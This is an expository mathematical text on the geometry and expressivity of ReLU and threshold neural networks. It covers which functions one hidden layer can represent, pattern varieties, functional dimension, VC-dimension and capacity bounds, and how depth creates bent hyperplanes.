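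Fu (2025), in *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the condition is also sufficient for networks without biases whose weights are rational numbers. For the construction, suppose a function has finitely many pieces and its jump is constant along the full hyperplane through each crease, counting the jump as zero where there is no crease. Subtracting one unit with the matching jump for each hyperplane leaves a function with no creases, which must be a single affine function. Two more units can supply its linear part, because $a\cdot x=\max(0,a\cdot x)-\max(0,-a\cdot x)$. A function with creases along $k$ hyperplanes therefore needs at most $k+2$ units.

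Fu assumes rational weights because toric geometry, the branch of algebraic geometry behind the proof, works with cones that have rational edges. The subtraction argument also covers real weights and biases. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes one-hidden-layer functions in this more general setting. The hyperplanes, the jump along each one and the affine function on a single cell together determine the function.

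### Creases that stop halfway

The function $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ has only three pieces, but no single hidden layer can represent it. It equals 0 where both inputs are negative, and elsewhere it equals the larger input. Its creases are three rays from the origin:

- the ray $x_1=0,\ x_2\le0$, where the function changes from $0$ to $x_1$
- the ray $x_2=0,\ x_1\le0$, where it changes from $0$ to $x_2$
- the ray $x_1=x_2\ge0$, where it changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$

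The gradient jumps by $(1,0)$ across the lower half of the line $x_1=0$. Across the upper half the jump is zero, because the function is $x_2$ on both sides. The units of a network that switch along this line would need jumps that add up to $(1,0)$ on the lower half and to zero on the upper half, but their sum is constant along the whole line, however many units there are.

Whole lines as creases are not enough either. One of Fu's examples contains the function

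$$\max(0,x_1,x_1-x_2)-\max(0,x_1,x_2)$$

whose creases are the complete lines $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ and $x_1=x_2$. Crossing $x_1=0$ from left to right changes the gradient by $(1,0)$ on the upper half of the line and by $(-1,0)$ on the lower half. For these three lines, the continuous functions that are linear on each of the six cones have six free numbers, one value on each ray. Linear functions account for two of the six. Fu calculates that one hidden layer covers only three of the remaining four dimensions.

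The obstruction applies only to exact representation. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough hidden layer can approximate $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ as closely as desired on any bounded region.

A second hidden layer makes it possible to represent $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$. Fu's network for this function has the first-layer units $\max(0,x_2)$, $\max(0,-x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. Their sum with weights $1$, $-1$ and $1$ is $x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. A ReLU in the second layer then takes the maximum of this sum and zero.

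*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains that maxima are the hardest case because every continuous piecewise linear function of $d$ inputs is a weighted sum of maxima of $d+1$ affine functions. *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (2023) studies the older conjecture that weighted sums of maxima of only $d$ affine functions cannot produce $\max(0,x_1,\dots,x_d)$. The jump argument proves the case $d=2$, because a maximum of two affine functions is an affine function plus one ReLU unit.

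Nobody knows of a continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, that needs more than two hidden layers, as Wang and Basu (2026) note in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows by computer-assisted search that two hidden layers can represent the maximum of up to 12 numbers, and therefore every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs.

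### Counting the free numbers

*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, by Bella Finkel, Yaoying Fu and Chenxi Wu, works through a network with two inputs, three units, one output and no biases. The weight vectors are $(0,1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the three lines make six cones. Write $v_k=\alpha_kw_k$ for the jump of unit $k$. Going counterclockwise, the gradients are:

| Pattern | Gradient |
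|---|---|
| 100 | $v_1$ |
| 110 | $v_1+v_2$ |
| 111 | $v_1+v_2+v_3$ |
| 011 | $v_2+v_3$ |
| 001 | $v_3$ |
| 000 | $0$ |

Six unrelated linear pieces would have 12 coefficients. Each line separates two pairs of cones, and the jump in the gradient must be the same for both pairs, which gives one vector equation per line. Any two of these three equations imply the third, so together they remove four degrees of freedom. The gradient must also be zero where every unit is off, which removes two more. The remaining six are the coordinates of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$.

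A network with several outputs has an output weight vector $\alpha_k$ for each unit, and the jump becomes the matrix $\alpha_kw_k^\top$, with one row per output and one column per input. With $d$ inputs and $q$ outputs, this matrix depends on $d+q$ weights. One of them is redundant, because doubling $w_k$ and halving $\alpha_k$ gives the same matrix. For $m$ units, the number of free numbers is therefore

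$$m(d+q-1)$$

provided no weight vector is zero and no two are parallel. The next table compares this with the number of coefficients in unrelated pieces, for one output and weight vectors in general position.

| Units $m$ | Inputs $d$ | Cones | Coefficients in unrelated pieces | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 92 | 276 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 524,288 | 5,242,880 | 200 |

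The formula does not depend on the number of cones. For three inputs and one output, a network with weight vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ has six cones and one with the three coordinate vectors has eight, but both have nine free numbers.

Biases add a little freedom. In the seven-cell example, each of the three units contributes an affine function with three coefficients, and the constant $c$ adds one more. That makes ten free parameters, compared with 21 for seven unrelated affine pieces.

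### The equations that the pieces satisfy

For a fixed set of activation patterns, the corresponding linear pieces satisfy certain polynomial equations whatever the weights are. Alexandr and Montúfar introduced the ReLU pattern variety, which is the set of all solutions to these equations. Its definition leaves out inequalities, so the variety also contains pieces from weights that don't produce all of these patterns.

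Alexandr and Montúfar found a large family of constraints on the pieces. Add up several pieces with whole-number coefficients, and add up their patterns with the same coefficients. The rank of the combined matrix is at most the number of nonzero entries in the combined pattern. They then asked which finite selection of these constraints implies all the others. Finkel and colleagues answer this for one hidden layer without biases, when the weight vectors are nonzero and no two are parallel. Three kinds of equation are enough:

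- the jump across a unit's hyperplane is the same at every wall
- one chosen piece equals the sum of the jumps of its active units
- each jump matrix has rank at most one, so all its 2 by 2 determinants vanish

The second kind of equation is necessary because the other two concern only differences between pieces. If every piece were the same nonzero matrix, all the jumps would be zero, so the other two kinds would hold but the second would fail. With a single output, there are no equations of the third kind, so the pieces satisfy only linear equations.

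The proof moves from cell to cell by flipping one unit at a time, so it applies only when such steps connect all the patterns in the set. *Defining equations for two-block shallow ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) studies sets of two patterns, which may differ in many units. Suppose $a$ units are on only in the first pattern, $b$ only in the second and $c$ in both. The first piece then has rank at most $a+c$, the second has rank at most $b+c$, and their difference has rank at most $a+b$. For example, if a network has ten inputs and ten outputs and the two patterns differ in three units, the difference between the two 10 by 10 matrices has rank at most three.

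### Different weights with the same function

The function stays the same if we renumber the units, or if we multiply $w_k$ and $b_k$ by a positive number and divide $\alpha_k$ by the same number. Rescaling leaves every activation pattern unchanged, and renumbering only reorders the bits of each pattern.

A third change, replacing $w_k$ and $b_k$ by their negatives, reverses the bit of unit $k$ by swapping its on and off sides. The hyperplane and the jump stay the same, because crossing the hyperplane now removes $-\alpha_kw_k$ from the gradient where it used to add $\alpha_kw_k$. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the change only subtracts the affine term $\alpha_k(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$ from the function. If the vectors $\alpha_kw_k$ of several units sum to zero, their affine terms sum to a constant, so we can reverse all of these units at once and preserve the function by adjusting $c$.

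Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three units whose output weights all equal 1:

$$\max(0,x_1+x_2-2)+\max(0,-x_1-1)+\max(0,-x_2-1)-6$$

$$\max(0,-x_1-x_2+2)+\max(0,x_1+1)+\max(0,x_2+1)-10$$

The two networks compute the same function. At the origin both output $-6$, but every unit is off in the first network and on in the second. The creases of a function show where its units switch, but not which side of a crease each unit is active on.

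Ramakrishnan proves that this reversal is the only way different weights can give the same one-hidden-layer function, apart from immediate symmetries such as renumbering and rescaling. For a dense set of weights, no reversal is possible. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls it a hidden symmetry when two sets of weights give the same function but renumbering and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. A lemma in that paper rules out hidden symmetries under certain conditions. Ramakrishnan's example meets those conditions and still has a hidden symmetry, so the lemma needs stronger conditions.

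Reversals are easier inside a deep network. The inputs to later layers are never negative, so units there with nonnegative weights and bias are always on. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that these units can absorb the affine term left over from a reversal. They also construct a network in which each pair of consecutive layers has only the standard symmetries, but the whole network has more.

### Functional dimension

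The functional dimension measures how many independent ways small changes to the weights and biases can change the function. For any finite list of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to every weight and bias form a matrix. The functional dimension is the largest rank of this matrix over all such lists.

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) illustrates it with a network that has seven parameters and a ReLU on its output:

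$$f(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,2x-5)+\max(0,-x+4)+1\bigr)$$

The functional dimension here is 5, two less than the number of parameters, because rescaling makes one parameter redundant for each of the two hidden units. Counting from the pieces gives the same number. The pieces are $5-x$, $x$ and $2x-4$, with creases at 2.5 and 4. A continuous function with three pieces has six free numbers: three slopes, two crease positions and one height. In this network, one hidden unit is on in the left interval, the other is on in the right interval, and both are on in the middle. The middle slope must therefore be the sum of the outer two, $-1+2=1$, which reduces the six free numbers to five.

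For one hidden layer without biases, Finkel and colleagues derive an exact formula. If the weight vectors are nonzero and no two are parallel, the functional dimension is

$$m(d+q-1)-(d-1)z$$

where $z$ is the number of units whose output weights are all zero. Rotating the hyperplane of such a unit has no effect on the function.

The functional dimension depends on the weights, not just the function they represent. A network with two inputs and two units can represent $\max(0,x_1)$ with one unit and give the other, $\max(0,x_2)$, an output weight of zero. The formula then gives a functional dimension of 3. Two copies of $\max(0,x_1)$, each with output weight $\tfrac12$, produce the same function, but the functional dimension is only 2. This is because, to first order, any small change to these weights adds only a linear function on the half-plane $x_1>0$.

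Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use the rank on a fixed set of inputs, which they call the batch functional dimension. They prove that the activation patterns on those inputs determine this dimension for almost all weights. In their experiments on MNIST images of handwritten digits, the batch functional dimension fell during training, while the largest rank over all possible inputs stayed close to the number of parameters. The trained networks could therefore vary in many more ways across input space than on the training data.

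### When the set of patterns changes

The derivatives above hold the patterns fixed while the weights change slightly. Finkel and colleagues call a network pattern-stable if all sufficiently small weight changes leave its set of patterns unchanged. They prove that a network with one hidden layer and no biases is pattern-stable exactly when every $\min(d,m)$ of its weight vectors are linearly independent, which is the general position condition for central arrangements. The weights that fail this condition form a set of measure zero.

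If no weight vector is zero, sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve every existing pattern, because a point inside each cell satisfies strict inequalities. It is harder to show that no new pattern appears. A pattern is missing when some of the vectors $w_k$ (for units that are on) and $-w_k$ (for units that are off) add up to zero with positive coefficients. In general position such a sum involves $d+1$ vectors, and a small change to the weights only adjusts the coefficients, so the pattern stays missing. When the sum involves fewer vectors, a small change can make the pattern appear. For example, with weight vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, the patterns 110 and 001 are missing because the third vector is the sum of the first two. Changing the third to $(1,1,\varepsilon)$, for any nonzero $\varepsilon$, makes both patterns appear.

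Finkel and colleagues also compare several senses in which two networks can have equivalent patterns. In the table, each relation implies the one below it. The last column shows when a relation also implies the one above it, for networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

| Relation between two networks | Does it imply the relation above? |
|---|---|
| Same cells, walls and lower-dimensional faces, with the same labels | |
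| Same set of patterns | Always |
| Same set of patterns after renumbering the units | Not in general |
| Same pattern variety after reordering the pieces | Yes with at least two inputs and two outputs, if no weight vectors are zero or parallel |
| Same pattern variety after a linear change of coordinates | Not in general |
| Pattern varieties with the same intrinsic structure | Not in general |

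The networks with six and eight cones illustrate the last row, since their varieties have the same structure but different numbers of pieces. Even networks with the same number of cells can have different kinds of pattern set. A network with two inputs and ten units whose lines are all distinct always has 20 cones, but the paper's counting formula gives 34 kinds of pattern set that remain different under any renumbering.

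Finkel and colleagues prove that in deeper networks without biases, too, pattern stability holds for almost all weights and the functional dimension never exceeds the dimension of the pattern variety. Their exact stability test, list of equations and dimension formulas apply only to one hidden layer. They expect similar results for networks with biases but leave them to future work.

With more layers, the set of patterns no longer determines how the cells fit together. In one example, the network has three inputs, four units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The second-layer unit's input is exactly zero along an edge where first-layer cells meet. An arbitrarily small weight change removes this coincidence without creating or destroying any full-dimensional cell. It is an open problem whether deeper networks are free of such coincidences for almost all weights.

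## Counting the labelings and Boolean functions a network can compute

The weights of a network can take any real values, so even a small network can represent infinitely many functions. To get a finite number, we can fix $n$ inputs and label each input $x$ with 1 if the output $f(x)$ is positive and 0 otherwise. As the weights vary, the network produces at most $2^n$ labelings of these inputs.

The growth function $\Pi(n)$ of an architecture is the largest number of labelings it can produce on a set of $n$ points. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest $n$ for which $\Pi(n)=2^n$, or infinity if there is no largest such $n$. An architecture therefore has VC dimension at least $n$ if it can label some set of $n$ points in every possible way.

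A threshold unit outputs 1 when $w\cdot x+b>0$ and 0 otherwise. Cover's theorem gives its growth function, $\Pi(n)=R_0(n,d+1)$, where the bias accounts for the extra dimension. This equals $2^n$ up to $n=d+1$, so the VC dimension is $d+1$. In the plane it is 3, because a line can produce all eight labelings of a triangle's corners. Three points on one line can't receive the labels 1, 0, 1 in that order, but the definition requires only one suitable set of three points.

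A growth function either equals $2^n$ for every $n$ or eventually falls to a polynomial, as *Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (2025) explains. If the VC dimension is a finite number $v$, the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma gives

$$\Pi(n)\le\sum_{k=0}^{v}\binom{n}{k}$$

The right-hand side is $R(n,v)$, the cell count for hyperplanes in general position.

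### XOR and two hidden units

If we append a 1 to each corner of the unit square, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, any three of the resulting vectors are linearly independent, so one threshold unit can produce $R_0(4,3)=14$ of the 16 labelings of the corners. The two it cannot produce are XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and its complement, XNOR.

To see why, write $z(x)=w\cdot x+b$ for the unit's input. Then

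$$z(0,0)+z(1,1)=w_1+w_2+2b=z(0,1)+z(1,0)$$

XOR requires both terms on the right to be positive and neither term on the left to be positive, which is impossible. *Chapter 8* of an online university course on neural networks also gives a geometric proof. The segment joining the two corners labeled 0 crosses the segment joining the two labeled 1 at the centre of the square, so no line can separate the pairs. The chapter's code ran the classical learning rule for a threshold unit through the four points 100 times, and every pass had errors.

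Two hidden threshold units are enough. In one of the two constructions in *Chapter 11* of the same course, hidden unit $h_1$ is on when $x_1+x_2>0.5$, hidden unit $h_2$ is on when $x_1+x_2>1.5$, and the output is on when $h_1-h_2>0.5$.

| Hidden pattern $h_1h_2$ | Corners with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| 10 | $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| 11 | $(1,1)$ | 0 |

The hidden units switch along two parallel lines, which divide the plane into three cells. Both corners labeled 1 lie in the middle cell, so the output unit receives the same pattern for both and can separate it from the other two patterns. Reversing the signs in the output unit gives XNOR. With a single hidden threshold unit, the output would depend only on that unit's bit, so it could only copy the bit, reverse it or stay constant.

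Two ReLU units can also do it. The function

$$\max(0,x_1+x_2)-2\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)-\tfrac12$$

is $\tfrac12$ at the two corners labeled 1 and $-\tfrac12$ at the others.

### Cutting parameter space layer by layer

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, give a general way to bound the number of labelings for larger ReLU networks by dividing up the parameter space. Fix $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let the network have $L$ hidden layers of widths $m_1,\dots,m_L$ and one output. Let $W$ be the number of weights and biases, so that the parameter space has $W$ dimensions.

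Each data point gives one hyperplane for each first-layer unit, as in the weight space of a single unit. These $nm_1$ hyperplanes divide parameter space into regions. Within each region, every first-layer unit has a fixed activation pattern on the data.

Within one piece, each first-layer output at each data point is either zero or a fixed affine function of the parameters. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its own weights. If only the first of its incoming units is on at $x_i$, for example, its input there is

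$$v_1(w_1\cdot x_i+b_1)+c$$

This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the parameters, because $v_1$ multiplies $w_1$ and $b_1$. The parameters at which it is zero form a curved surface, so the formulas for hyperplanes no longer apply.

Bartlett and colleagues instead use a version of Warren's lemma (1968). It concerns the sign patterns of $k$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $p$ variables, meaning the lists of which polynomials are positive. When $k\ge p$, there are at most

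$$2\left(\frac{2ekD}{p}\right)^p$$

such patterns. For $D=1$ the polynomials describe hyperplanes, and the lemma gives a somewhat looser version of the bound $(ek/p)^p$ that follows from the cell count.

The same step works for every layer. Let $W_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$. Within a piece where the patterns of all earlier layers are fixed, the inputs to layer $i$ at the $n$ points are $nm_i$ polynomials of degree at most $i$ in $W_i$ variables. Their signs divide the piece into at most $2(2en\,i\,m_i/W_i)^{W_i}$ smaller pieces, where the patterns of layer $i$ are also fixed.

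After the last hidden layer, the network's outputs on the data are $n$ polynomials of degree at most $L+1$ on each piece, and the lemma bounds the number of labelings they can produce there. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers, with $m_{L+1}=1$ for the output, gives for $n\ge W$

$$\Pi(n)\le\prod_{i=1}^{L+1}2\left(\frac{2en\,i\,m_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}$$

The exponents add up to at most $(L+1)W$, so the growth function is bounded by a polynomial in $n$ of that degree. For large enough $n$, $2^n$ exceeds this bound.

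The network of the seven-cell example has two inputs, three hidden units and 13 parameters, nine of them in the hidden layer. The bound becomes

$$\Pi(n)\le 2\left(\frac{6en}{9}\right)^{9}\cdot 2\left(\frac{4en}{13}\right)^{13}$$

which first drops below $2^n$ at $n=170$. No set of 170 points can therefore receive every labeling from this architecture, and its VC dimension is at most 169.

With one hidden layer, the exact formulas for hyperplanes give a better bound. Each of the three units has at most $R_0(n,3)$ patterns on $n$ points of the plane. Once these patterns are fixed, the output is linear in ten quantities: the six coordinates of the vectors $\alpha_jw_j$, the three numbers $\alpha_jb_j$, and $c$. The network can therefore produce at most $R_0(n,10)$ labelings for each choice of patterns, and at most $R_0(n,3)^3\,R_0(n,10)$ in total. This product falls below $2^n$ at $n=76$, so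 the VC dimension is at most 75. The general argument needs polynomials because fixing only the first layer's activation patterns doesn't make a deeper network linear in this way.

*On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) applies the partition to network derivatives, which are also polynomials in the parameters on each piece.

### Upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension

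If a network can label $n$ points in every way, then $2^n$ is at most the product above. Taking logarithms shows that $n$ is at most of order $WL\log W$. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum (1995) had proved an upper bound of order $W^2$, and Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir (1998) one of order $WL\log W+WL^2$. For a fixed number of layers, the new bound is of order $W\log W$. For layers of equal width, it is roughly the width squared times the depth squared, times a logarithm. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) uses the bound in this form.

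Parameters closer to the input contribute more to this bound. A first-layer weight appears in the polynomials of every later layer, so it adds to all $L+1$ exponents, while an output weight adds to only one. Threshold units output constants on each piece, so the inputs to the next layer's units are affine functions of that layer's weights alone, and each weight adds to only one exponent. The exponents then sum to $W$, and the VC dimension is at most of order $W\log W$ at any depth.

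A classifier's VC dimension depends on how the function uses its parameters as well as on how many it has. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) notes that the classifier that labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$ has infinite VC dimension, even though $a$ is its only parameter.

For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues construct ReLU networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times $WL\log(W/L)$. The networks store an arbitrary table of bits with $A$ rows and $B$ columns. Each row is written as a binary fraction, such as $0.1011$, and becomes one weight. An input specifies a row and a column. The first layer selects the weight for that row, and later layers extract the weight's binary digits and return the digit for that column. Since the table can hold any bits, networks of this form can produce all labelings of the $AB$ inputs.

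The 1998 paper used this method but read one digit at a time, with $A$ of order $W$ and $B$ of order $L$. The newer construction reads $r$ digits at once by testing which of $2^r$ equal intervals contains the number. With $r=2$, the binary number $0.1011$ lies in the third quarter of the unit interval, so its first two digits are 10, and $0.11$ is left for the next step. Choosing $r$ well raises $B$ to order $L\log(W/L)$.

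This method can't give a better lower bound. Reading the last of $B$ digits means distinguishing odd integers from even ones up to $2^B$, so the output must go up and down about $2^B$ times as the input increases. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers has enough pieces for this only if $B$ is at most of order $L\log(W/L)$. The number of rows is at most $W$.

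The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor when $L$ is at most $W^{0.99}$, which covers practical networks. They also agree when $L$ is proportional to $W$, since the older bound of order $W^2$ then applies. Between these cases, the bounds still differ by a logarithmic factor.

The lower bound holds for specially built networks, not for every architecture with the same $W$ and $L$. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) proves a lower bound on the VC dimension for a wide range of networks with equal-width layers of threshold units and some linear units. The VC dimension grows with the number of linear units. With enough linear units, it has the same order as that of ReLU networks of the same depth and width, up to a logarithmic factor, even though the network computes a piecewise constant function.

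### The capacity of threshold networks

If the inputs are lists of $d$ bits, there are only $2^d$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{2^d}$ Boolean functions on them. The next table shows how many of these functions one threshold unit can compute, and the upper bound $R_0(2^d,d+1)$ from Cover's theorem.

| $d$ | Boolean functions | One threshold unit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
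| 3 | 256 | 104 | 128 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 3,882 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 412,736 |

The bound exceeds the true number for $d \ge 3$ because the corners of a cube are not in general position. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (Irmatov, 2020) proves that the ratio of the two still tends to 1 as $d$ grows. At $d=9$, however, the true number is only about 1% of the bound. The logarithms of the two numbers agree much more closely, and both numbers are roughly $2^{d^2}$.

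Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, define the capacity $C$ of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute on binary inputs. This is the number of bits needed to specify one of those functions, so it limits how much information training can store in the network. A threshold unit with $d$ inputs has a capacity of about $d^2$ bits, or about $d$ bits per weight. The limit holds even if the weights have infinite precision, because sets of weights that compute the same function are counted only once.

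For a network of threshold units, let $m_0=d$ be the number of inputs, $m_1,\dots,m_L$ the widths of the hidden layers and $m_{L+1}$ the number of outputs. The formula is

$$C\approx\sum_{k=0}^{L}\min(m_0,\dots,m_k)\;m_k\,m_{k+1}$$

where $\approx$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that don't depend on the depth or the widths.

The upper bound comes from counting labelings one unit at a time. A unit in layer $k+1$ receives $m_k$ bits. If these bits can form at most $S$ patterns, then by Cover's formula the unit can compute at most about $S^{m_k}$ functions, and the base-2 logarithm of this count is $m_k\log_2S$. A layer of $s$ units can output at most $2^s$ patterns, so $\log_2S$ is at most the smallest width up to layer $k$. Multiplying $m_k\log_2S$ by the number of units in layer $k+1$, $m_{k+1}$, gives one term of the sum.

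The lower bound is harder because different hidden layers might produce the same final output. With one hidden layer, Baldi and Vershynin avoid this by using about $\log_2 m$ of the input bits to select which of the $m$ hidden units the output copies. Changing the function of any hidden unit then changes the function of the whole network. Further constructions extend the result to deeper networks.

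The formula assumes that each layer is fully connected to the next and to no other. The upper bound holds with a constant factor of 1 if every layer before the output has at least four units. The lower bound also requires that no layer be too small compared with later ones. In a network with $L+2$ layers, including input and output, layer $j$ must have more than $18\log_2((L+2)m_k)$ units for every later layer $k$.

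Networks with 1,000 binary inputs, 10,000 hidden units and one output meet these conditions in each of the arrangements below. The last column gives the value of the formula.

| Hidden layers | Connections | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 10,000 | 10.0 million | $1.0\times10^{10}$ |
| 2 layers of 5,000 | 30.0 million | $3.0\times10^{10}$ |
| 10 layers of 1,000 | 10.0 million | $1.0\times10^{10}$ |
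| 20 layers of 500 | 5.3 million | $2.9\times10^{9}$ |

As long as no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the capacity is about $d$ bits per connection at any depth. The networks with one and ten hidden layers therefore have nearly the same capacity. In the network with 20 layers, the narrower layers reduce the capacity to about 550 bits per connection.

Baldi and Vershynin conclude that deep networks tend to compute fewer functions than shallow ones, "everything else being equal". The difference is clearest when the total number of units $N$, inputs included, is fixed and divided equally among $\ell$ layers, because the capacity is then about $N^3/\ell^2$. The difference disappears in their own comparison of networks with equal numbers of connections and hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

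The formula also shows that, once the hidden layer has divided input space into cells, the output unit can produce only a small fraction of the possible labelings. In the plane, 100 threshold units make at most 5,051 cells. That many cells have $2^{5051}$ binary labelings, but for fixed hidden weights one output unit can produce at most about $2^{1230}$ of them. More hidden layers would allow other labelings but couldn't subdivide a cell, because all inputs in a cell produce the same bits for the next layer.

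Baldi and Vershynin conjecture that essentially the same formula holds for ReLU networks with binary inputs. A single ReLU unit followed by a threshold still has a capacity of about $d^2$ bits. For a deep ReLU network, the growth-function bound limits the capacity to at most about $dLW$ bits, but they leave open whether the capacity has an extra factor from depth, as the VC dimension does.

### Limits on approximation and generalisation

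Counting labelings gives a lower bound on the size of a network that can approximate every function in a class. One such class consists of the functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube whose values at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs. On a grid of points $6\varepsilon$ apart, a function in this class can have bumps of height $3\varepsilon$ at any chosen points and be zero at the others. A network that approximates each of these functions to within $\varepsilon$ must output at least $2\varepsilon$ at the chosen points and at most $\varepsilon$ at the others, so it can produce every labeling of the roughly $(6\varepsilon)^{-d}$ grid points.

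Since the VC dimension is at most $cW^2$ for some constant $c$, the network needs at least $c^{-1/2}(6\varepsilon)^{-d/2}$ parameters. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) states this bound for ReLU networks. With 20 inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 1,024. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) shows that measuring the average error instead of the largest error doesn't make the task much easier for standard classes of smooth functions.

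For generalisation, meaning accuracy on new inputs, the simplest argument uses the capacity. Suppose a function mislabels more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The probability that it labels $n$ independent random examples correctly is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the architecture can compute $2^C$ functions, the probability that any such bad function fits all the examples is less than

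$$2^C e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

This becomes small once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C\ln2/\varepsilon$. Then any function in the class that fits the examples probably has an error below $\varepsilon$, however the training method found it. For the network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, guaranteeing an error below 10% in this way takes about 70 billion examples.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended the argument to infinite classes in 1971 by replacing the total number of functions with the growth function. A finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough examples, the error on the examples is close to the error on new inputs for every function in the class at once. The number of examples needed in the worst case is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

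This guarantee is of little use for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Achour and colleagues point out that neural networks can fit arbitrary labels. If an architecture can produce every labeling of the training points, some of its functions fit the data but are wrong almost everywhere else, and the count doesn't distinguish them from the functions that generalise. The count also doesn't depend on which function training selects or how the real inputs and labels are distributed, so a large VC dimension doesn't imply that a trained network will generalise badly.

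Baldi and Vershynin suggest that the smaller capacity of deep architectures partly explains why they tend not to overfit, an effect they call structural regularization. The argument has some force where depth lowers the capacity, as in the network with 20 layers. But the formula still gives that network a capacity of 2.9 billion bits, so the guarantee above would require about 20 billion examples for 10% error. They also describe the functions of deep networks as more regular and interesting, but that is a claim about the kind of function and can't be inferred from the number of functions alone.

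The definition of VC dimension lets us choose the most favourable points, so a large VC dimension does not mean that a network can fit a particular data set. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, studies when a given architecture can memorise given data, and whether having more connections than data points is enough.

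## How depth multiplies regions

ReLU outputs vary within a first-layer cell, unlike the outputs of threshold units, so later layers can cut the cells again, and a single later unit can cut in many places. For a fixed input dimension, the largest possible number of regions therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with the width of a single layer.

### Bent hyperplanes

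A second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Within one first-layer cell, this sum is an affine function of the network's input, so the unit switches along part of a hyperplane. Crossing into the next cell changes the state of one first-layer unit, which changes the affine function and bends the boundary. The set of inputs at which a later unit switches is called a bent hyperplane.

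For a worked picture, take the three lines $s=0$, $t=0$ and $s+t=1$ of the seven-cell example, but reverse the first two units so that all three are off inside the triangle:

$$h_1=\max(0,-s),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-t),\qquad h_3=\max(0,s+t-1)$$

Then add a second-layer unit whose input is $h_1+h_2+h_3-1$.

| First-layer pattern | Input of the second-layer unit | Where the unit switches |
|---|---|---|
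| 000 (the triangle) | $-1$ | nowhere |
| 100 | $-s-1$ | from $(-1,0)$ to $(-1,2)$ |
| 101 | $t-2$ | from $(-1,2)$ to $(0,2)$ |
| 001 | $s+t-2$ | from $(0,2)$ to $(2,0)$ |
| 011 | $s-2$ | from $(2,0)$ to $(2,-1)$ |
| 010 | $-t-1$ | from $(2,-1)$ to $(0,-1)$ |
| 110 | $-s-t-1$ | from $(0,-1)$ to $(-1,0)$ |

The six segments form a hexagon around the triangle, with a corner wherever the hexagon crosses one of the three lines. The hexagon splits six of the seven cells, making 13 regions. A fourth straight line would have split at most four cells, making at most 11 regions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates a network of the same kind, whose second-layer boundary is also a closed ring of six segments.

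A bent hyperplane can also consist of separate parts. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with a single input $x$. The first-layer units are $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,1-x)$, and the second-layer unit has the input

$$4\max(0,x)+2\max(0,1-x)-3$$

The unit's pre-activation is zero at $x=-\tfrac12$ and $x=\tfrac12$, so the unit is off between these points and on outside them. A first-layer unit with a single real input can switch only once.

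Bends allow two hidden layers to represent $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$. In Fu's network for this function, the second-layer unit switches where $\max(x_1,x_2)=0$, a line with a right-angled corner at the origin. Its two halves are two of the function's three creases. The third crease lies on the first-layer line $x_1=x_2$ and stops at the origin because the second-layer unit is off beyond that point.

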